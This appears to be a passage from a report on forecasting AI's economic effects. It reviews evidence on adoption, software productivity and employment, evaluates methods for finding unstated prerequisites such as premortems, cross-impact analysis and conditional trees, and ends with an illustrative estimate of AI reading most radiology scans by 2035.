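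If the three steps happened one after another, their durations would add up. A capability that arrived in 2030, needed five years to become a reliable product and took another 15 to spread would transform the economy in about 2050. But the steps can overlap, as they did for Covid-19 vaccines, and companies are already building products for models that don't exist yet.

The more serious reply is that advanced AI could remove several bottlenecks at once. Electric motors could not redesign a factory, but an AI that does the work of skilled employees could connect itself to a company's records, rewrite its procedures, test the result and train the staff, which would speed up both application and adoption. AI could also spread through new companies that use it from the start and take customers from firms that are slow to change. These mechanisms work best where the product is software. They help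 much less with power stations, clinical trials or regulators who want years of evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor would add that somebody must first trust the AI enough to let it make the changes.

Adoption so far has been faster than the economists in the survey expected. Karger and colleagues gave their respondents an estimate that generative AI assisted about 3.4 percent of work hours in 2024. The similar figure used to score LEAP's forecasts was 5.7 percent at the end of 2025. If the two figures are comparable and the pace continued, the share would pass 10 percent in early 2027, a level the median economist expected in 2030.

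### More code, and rather more software

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI has become much better at writing it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers who had not. Commits, which are saved changes to a project, rose by 40 percent with tools that complete a line of code, 140 percent once developers also used interactive agents, and 180 percent with agents that work alone.

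The gains shrank at each later stage. MIT Sloan reported that developers with the tools started 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases. In four app marketplaces, the researchers found a moderate rise in new apps but no rise in total use, which also depends on how much time people have.

Demirer and colleagues estimate σ between AI and human effort at 0.25, close to the value that Jones and Tonetti chose for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti's model gives a rough limit on how much additional coding can increase software releases. If coding were 57 percent of the cost of a release, 2.8 times as much coding would yield 1.3 times as many releases, which matches the data, and unlimited coding would yield only 1.33 times as many. This limit applies to today's way of working. Developers could exceed it by spending the saved time on design and testing, and AI is learning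 to do some of that work too.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests per developer, which are proposed changes for colleagues to approve, did double. The share that the company later reversed did not rise, which suggests that quality held up. But developers under orders to double their output may have split their work into smaller pull requests. Pull requests also come before a release, so the result is compatible with the much smaller gain that Demirer and colleagues found at a later stage.

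In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. These are the scientists' own impressions, but they fit the idea that faster thinking moves the bottleneck to experiments. A forecaster who looked only at how quickly AI produces hypotheses would miss that bottleneck.

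Slow gains now are weak evidence of slow gains later, because the effect of automation may be uneven. *Workflows and Automation* argues that automating the first few tasks in a closely connected group raises output little, since workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest, and that automating the remaining tasks raises it more. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related result for steps that follow one another. A small improvement in AI can let it run a whole chain without a person in the middle, and the gain then comes all at once. A forecaster who extrapolated the trend from commits to releases would miss such a jump.

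### Revenue is large, and the economy is much larger

AI companies have brought in more revenue than most forecasters expected. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue at an annual rate of $100 billion. That much customer spending is good evidence that people find AI useful at work.

Output growth and employment have barely changed. Output growth was 2.4 percent in the five years to 2025, close to its earlier pace, and labour productivity grew by 1.9 percent. Labour force participation was about 62 percent in February 2026, around half a percentage point lower than 13 months before, and ageing would have reduced it anyway.

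The two sets of figures are compatible because AI revenue is small relative to GDP. American GDP was about $30 trillion in 2025, so the $100 billion that customers pay for AI is a third of one percent of it, and some of those customers are abroad. Even if AI were worth three times what customers pay, it would add only around 1 percent of GDP, spread over several years. Spending on AI also adds to GDP before any gains from using it do. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle invested about $448 billion in 2025, much of it in data centres, and building a data centre counts as output whether or not the computers inside make anyone more productive.

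Studies of particular groups of workers have found larger changes than appear in national totals, although they disagree about the cause. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether the employer had adopted AI. Davis found that employment in highly exposed industries had lagged since late 2022 but that wages there had not fallen.

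The survey's first economic forecasts can be checked in 2030, but the results may not be very informative. The economists' median growth forecasts for the slow and rapid scenarios differ by 1.3 percentage points, less than the 1.5-point standard deviation of their pooled overall forecast. A recession or an ordinary boom could hide that difference.

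## Methods for finding unstated prerequisites, and how well they work

The economists who forecast growth under rapid AI progress had conditions in mind that nobody asked them to list with probabilities. Intelligence analysts, military planners and project managers use several procedures to make such conditions explicit. Most tests of these procedures have measured how many conditions people think of, or how confident they feel in a plan afterwards. Very few have measured whether forecasts become more accurate.

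### Writing down what must be true

The simplest procedure is the key assumptions check, which the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* describes for intelligence analysts. Analysts write down their conclusion, then every premise, stated or not, that must be true for it to hold. For each premise, they ask why it must be true and what evidence would undermine it, and they keep only those the conclusion depends on.

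One of the primer's examples is the search for the Washington-area sniper in 2002. Many people assumed that he was working alone and driving a white van, but the attackers were two men in a blue car. Questioning these assumptions would have given the police a reason not to concentrate on vans, though it would not have told them which car to look for.

Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, compared intelligence publications that used techniques of this kind with others that did not. Those that used them covered a broader range of outcomes and implications, but in some cases readers still could not see the key assumptions. This comparison was about how thorough the analysis was, and nobody seems to have tested whether the check makes forecasts more accurate. A 2004 U.S. law requires such techniques, but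 about a third of the 80 analysts who answered a survey at one agency said they never used them.

Assumption-based planning, which the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army, also specifies what to do about each assumption. Davis (2012) covers it in a review of RAND's methods for planning under uncertainty. Planners look for assumptions that could fail within the plan's lifetime and are "load-bearing", meaning that the plan would have to change if they failed. For each one, they name a signpost that would give early warning, an action that might keep the assumption true, and a hedge in case it fails anyway.

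For Amazon's drones, one load-bearing assumption was that neighbours would put up with the noise. Complaints in the first launch town would have been a signpost, a quieter drone might have kept the assumption true, and a second launch town would have been a hedge. Planners can do all this without estimating probabilities, which makes the method practical but leaves no probabilities to score. There seems to be no test of its effect on forecasting accuracy.

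### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, people assume that a project has already failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the technique, and in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) he contrasts it with the usual meeting in which a manager asks what might go wrong. The leader describes the plan and announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everybody then writes down reasons alone, including ones they would normally keep quiet about. They take turns reading out one reason each until all are recorded, and the manager revises the plan. In one military project, a team member who had said nothing until then pointed out that the software would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. Running efficiently on those laptops was a hidden prerequisite, and the developers already had a fix that they had been reluctant to mention.

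The usual evidence for the premortem comes from a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. Klein's article describes this as a 30 percent gain in the ability to "correctly identify" reasons, but Collins notes in *The premortem* that the researchers counted the reasons without assessing their quality.

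A 2016 experiment by Gallop and colleagues, which Collins also describes, did assess quality. The researchers divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or premortems. The teams had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo. A panel that did not know which method each team had used scored the risks for creativity and plausibility, and the premortem teams found more that scored well on both. The plan came from a real project, so the panel could also check the lists against the unexpected problems that had occurred, and the premortem teams found more of those too. This is the best evidence that the technique uncovers hidden prerequisites, although it comes from only about 20 teams and one project.

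Other researchers have measured how premortems affect confidence. In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 students to evaluate a plan for a university lockdown during a swine flu outbreak. A premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its disadvantages did. In *Premortem* (2020), Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott found a similar drop among 53 students who judged a plan for responding to a security breach. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and neither experiment had an actual outcome to compare the students' confidence with.

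People also don't always act on what they find. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams that each listed about 18 reasons their video game might fail. Many of the reasons concerned excessive complexity, but few teams simplified their designs. Across three studies and a pilot with 2,345 participants, *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) found that premortems reduced overconfidence but did not lead people to do more to improve their results. Participants also blamed their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. In a technology forecast, this bias might even help engineers notice outside conditions.

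Results in the field are mixed. In *Improving Planning*, Peabody (2017) had 52 army cadets plan and carry out six timed exercises in teams. Teams made fewer fouls when they used a premortem. In a second experiment, premortems did no better than asking people to consider the worst case. EFCOG, an association of contractors at American nuclear sites, reviewed 39 premortems from nearly eight years at one site. The reviewers, practitioners who already thought well of the method, judged the premortems very good at bringing out risks.

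Listing failures can also make a forecast too low. Hickman (2024), in *How Not To Predict The Future*, recalls estimating in September 2022 whether Xi Jinping would still lead China's Communist Party at the end of the year. Hickman, a skilled forecaster, thought of many ways Xi could lose the post, such as death, retirement or a coup, and gave each a small probability. This led Hickman to a 72 percent chance that Xi would stay, which he did, while the average forecaster on the same site gave 94 percent. At 1 percent each, about 33 independent ways of losing the post would lower the figure to 72 percent. A forecaster can counter this by imagining success in the same detail.

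### Judging how one condition affects another

Cross-impact analysis, which Theodore Gordon and H. Hayward published in 1968, estimates how the conditions on a list are linked, which the list alone doesn't show. Experts give each condition its own probability, then estimate, pair by pair, how much meeting one would raise or lower the chance of meeting the other. A computer picks a condition at random, simulates whether it is met based on its probability, and adjusts the probabilities of the rest. It repeats this until every condition is settled, then runs the whole process many times. The estimated probability that several conditions will all be met is the share of runs in which they are.

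A list of n events needs n × (n − 1) of these paired estimates, which is 20 for five events and 462 for 22. By the conjunction rule, the estimates also limit one another:

P(B given A) ≤ P(B) / P(A)

Suppose an expert gives drone permission an 80 percent chance and cheap delivery a 30 percent chance. The expert can't then claim that permission would raise the chance of cheap delivery to 50 percent, because the chance of both happening would be 40 percent, more than the 30 percent given to cheap delivery overall. The highest consistent figure is 37.5 percent.

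Correcting such contradictions doesn't necessarily improve a forecast. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, describe a 1988 study in which researchers calculated the probabilities of combined events from people's estimates of the parts. The calculated figures were no better calibrated than people's direct estimates of the same events, and people whose estimates were more consistent were not better calibrated. Wright and his co-authors warn that combining estimates magnifies any bias they share. No published study seems to have tested cross-impact analysis itself against the outcomes of long-range forecasts.

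The method also assumes that experts can judge conditional probabilities, and an exercise in Israel in 1975, described in Lanir and Kahneman's *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975* (2006), gives reason to doubt this. The foreign minister, Ygael Alon, wanted to know what would follow if Henry Kissinger's talks between Israel and Egypt failed. Zvi Lanir led a research centre at the foreign ministry, and Daniel Kahneman was already studying errors of judgement with Tversky. They and their colleagues chose 22 events that might worry a leader, such as all-out war with Syria or a change of regime in Jordan. Each event had to pass a "clairvoyance test", meaning that somebody who could see the future could say definitely whether it happened.

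Nineteen intelligence analysts, academics and ministry officials then estimated the chance of each event by the end of 1975, both if the talks succeeded and if they failed. They also said whether the reason for failure mattered, such as Israeli rigidity or Egyptian demands. The interviews lasted three hours on average. Analysts with access to secret intelligence gave much the same answers as the others.

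The final report was less than 2,000 words long, and its readers took little interest in the probabilities. The ministry's director-general learned that failure would raise the chance of war with Syria by ten percentage points and replied, "That is a small difference". Alon politely called the probabilities "interesting". He said the report had been unusually helpful because a few of its judgements and arguments had surprised him and made him think harder.

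When Lanir and Kahneman reread the report three decades later, they found that its core estimates were badly flawed. The experts had said that failed talks would make war more likely but would not affect the chance of regime change in Jordan or Saudi Arabia, even though war would surely have made those regimes less stable. Lanir and Kahneman concluded that the experts had judged whether failed talks would directly cause each event, an easier question than the one they had been asked.

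The omission may have mattered less than it sounds. If failure added 10 points to the chance of war, and war added 30 points to the chance that a regime would fall, failure would add only 3 points to the chance of its fall. But the same habit could cause large errors where prerequisites share a strong common cause. Someone who asks only whether legal approval would cause insurers to cover a product will miss what can be inferred from approval, such as that the product has performed well in trials.

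### Looking for events that would change the forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees don't need a complete list of steps. Forecasters look for earlier events that would change their minds about a distant one. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried this on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The procedure had four steps:

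1. In an interview of about an hour, an expert gives a probability for the distant outcome.
2. The expert names events, usually by 2030, 2050 and 2070, that have at least a 10 percent chance of happening and would change that probability substantially.
3. Question writers turn the events into questions with precise rules for settling them.
4. Other forecasters estimate the chance of each event, and the probability they would give the distant outcome if it happened and if it didn't.

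One simple measure of how informative a question is comes from the average amount a forecaster expects to change a forecast after learning the answer. Suppose a forecaster gives drone delivery a 20 percent chance of wide use. One question has an even chance of a yes, which would raise the forecast to 30 percent, while a no would lower it to 10. The expected change is ten points. Another question has a 1 percent chance of a yes, which would raise the forecast to 90 percent. The expected change is only 1.4 points, because the answer will almost certainly be no, which would barely lower the forecast.

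Interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then rated a selection of them alongside the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). But the most informative question overall, about whether AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffective, would remove only about 6 percent of the superforecasters' uncertainty, compared with 0.3 percent for the best popular question.

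These scores measure how much people expected to change their minds, based on a minute's thought or less about each forecast. The first questions resolve in 2030, so nobody has tested whether forecasters will update as they said, or whether doing so will make their forecasts more accurate. McCaslin and colleagues consider the method too laborious for most purposes and suggest that language models could do some of the work.

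So far, language models seem poor at finding unstated prerequisites. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models forecast 59 college basketball games nine times each, and 15 Metaculus questions about 30 times each. They defined a crux as a sub-question on which a model's own forecasts disagree and which may have affected the conclusion. They asked the models to name the cruxes in advance, then compared the answers with the disagreements that appeared. The two lists overlapped less than randomly shuffled lists would have. For one game, a model expected free throws to be a crux, but one point on which its forecasts differed was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

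Comparing many forecasts of the same event works better, and a group of people could compare their own forecasts this way. On the basketball games, comparing five of the nine forecasts revealed 61 percent of the cruxes that comparing all nine did. But a prerequisite that every forecaster overlooks causes no disagreement, so this method can't find it.

*CruxBench* (Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests the same skill against prediction markets. A model names questions that should bear on a market's outcome, and the researchers measure how far the price moves when each one is settled. The strongest model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for moments picked at random. One bit is the information gained by learning how a fair coin landed.

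RAND and Metaculus have combined questions of this type with scenario planning, in which people write several detailed accounts of the future without saying how likely each one is. Analysts break each scenario into the forces behind it and then into early signals, turn the most informative signals into forecasting questions, and go back to the scenarios when an answer surprises them. Metaculus had already tried something similar with the Future of Life Institute, using four scenarios for AI in 2030. RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (2026) recommends using forecasts alongside scenario planning and other existing techniques.

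RAND and Metaculus presented their combined method as exploratory, and it has no record of accuracy. It may not get one soon, because RAND has closed the forecasting programme that ran the work. RAND has compared the accuracy of two related methods, an expert workshop and an online forecasting group, according to a summary in ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026). Both groups estimated whether China could make advanced chip-printing machines by 2026 and 2030. They identified similar factors, and the workshop was slightly more accurate. The comparison covers only one question about one country, and nobody can score the 2030 forecasts yet.

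### Starting from similar cases

In any method that begins with a list, the list can determine the answer. Hickman estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI twice, getting 16.1 percent with Carlsmith's six premises and 1.7 percent with a colleague's breakdown into motive, means and opportunity. Hickman advises trying several breakdowns, averaging the results and then trusting one's instinct, but this advice is also untested.

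A forecaster can avoid listing prerequisites by choosing a reference class, a group of similar past cases. The forecaster finds how often the event happened in that group, then adjusts for whatever is unusual about the present case. Like the pass rates for drug trials, this rate already reflects unforeseen obstacles.

Kahneman gives an example from the 1970s in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. His team was writing a school course on decision-making and expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked one member, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had done. About 40 percent had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had also guessed two years, without thinking of those teams. Kahneman's team took eight years.

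When there are few cases, the raw rate can mislead. If an event happened in k of n cases, a common correction called Laplace's rule estimates the chance for the next case as

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The estimated chance of success is 33 percent after one failure and 8 percent after ten, so a single failure is weak evidence.

The choice of reference class can matter as much as the choice of steps. The studies of past technology forecasts found success rates from 14 to 76 percent, depending on what counted as success. There is also little direct evidence that reference classes help. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested four AI models on 100 questions about events in late 2024, using 38 sets of instructions.

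| Instruction | Change in average squared error (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Start from how often similar events happen | −0.011 |
| Imagine failure (premortem) | −0.008 |
| Use several reference classes | −0.004 |
| Break the event into parts | +0.007 |

These changes are small compared with the models' average squared errors of 0.21 to 0.23, and all of them could be due to chance. The instructions were only a sentence or two, the questions resolved within weeks and the models are now old. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well a person would forecast an event ten years away after spending a week finding a good reference class.

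### A worked estimate for radiology

Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists suggests a question to try these checks on: will AI alone read most American radiology scans by 2035? All the probabilities below are illustrative. A forecaster lists five steps and first judges each on its own.

| Step | Judged on its own | Judged given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| Software is accurate enough in ordinary hospitals | 80% | 80% |
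| Regulators and lawmakers let it work alone | 40% | 40% |
| Insurers cover its mistakes | 50% | 80% |
| Medicare and other payers pay for its readings | 50% | 80% |
| Hospitals adopt it for most scans | 60% | 70% |
| Product | 5% | 14% |

The first step is to define the event precisely enough to pass the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future could say whether it happened. For the forecast that AI alone will read most scans in 2035, the definition must settle whether a scan counts when a radiologist signs the report without opening the image. Here, a scan counts as read by AI alone if nobody looks at the image before the report goes to the patient's doctor, and "most" means more than half of all scans by number. Counting scans rather than hours of work makes the event easier to reach, because simple X-rays are the most common scans and among the quickest to read.

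The forecaster then asks of each step whether the outcome could happen without it. A change to the 1992 law that requires a doctor to interpret mammograms doesn't belong on the list, because mammograms are a small share of all scans and AI could read most scans with that law still in force. The insurance step needs broader wording, since a large hospital group could bear the cost of mistakes itself. So does the payment step, since an organisation that receives a fixed sum per patient needs no separate fee if the software saves it money. Accuracy, permission and adoption are harder to do without.

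If regulators give permission in 2034, hospitals will hardly have time to switch by 2035. The prerequisite "regulators let it work alone" therefore needs an earlier deadline, perhaps 2031.

The forecaster then looks for common causes. Regulators, insurers and payers would all examine much the same evidence about accuracy, and permission would make the other two more willing. With insurance and payment at 80 percent once permission is in place, and adoption at 70 percent, the combined probability rises from 5 to 14 percent. If insurance has a 50 percent chance overall and an 80 percent chance after permission, it must have roughly a one-in-three chance without permission. Few insurers would cover software that the law did not allow to work alone, so the separate estimate of 50 percent was probably too high.

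Another route is for radiologists to sign without looking, which might not need new permission. The chance that the software is accurate but doesn't get permission is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 percent. If there is a 5 percent chance that signing without looking becomes normal in that case, this route adds 2.4 percentage points and brings the total to about 17 percent.

The catch-all covers anything left out, such as an error that harms many patients or a campaign by doctors. The fault-tree experiments suggest that people make this allowance too small. If the catch-all has an 85 percent chance of causing no trouble, the total falls to 14 percent, which matches the earlier figure only by coincidence.

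Last, the forecaster compares the result with reference classes. Mullins found that 35 percent of long-range forecasts came true near their dates, but that figure is probably too high for this case, because many of those forecasts required only that something exist. A closer comparison is software that diagnoses diabetic eye disease from photographs without a doctor. American regulators allowed it in 2018 and Medicare later agreed to pay for it, but years afterwards it still handled only a small share of eye examinations. This is only one case, but if the forecaster found ten similar ones and machines had taken over most of the work in none of them, Laplace's rule would give a probability of 8 percent. An estimate of 14 percent lies between 8 and 35. That doesn't confirm the estimate, but one of 1 or 60 percent would have needed a good explanation.

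The list also shows which news would change the forecast most. If regulators let the software work alone in time, the first two steps will have succeeded, and the forecast will rise to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.85, or 38 percent. Proof of accuracy alone would raise it only to 18 percent.
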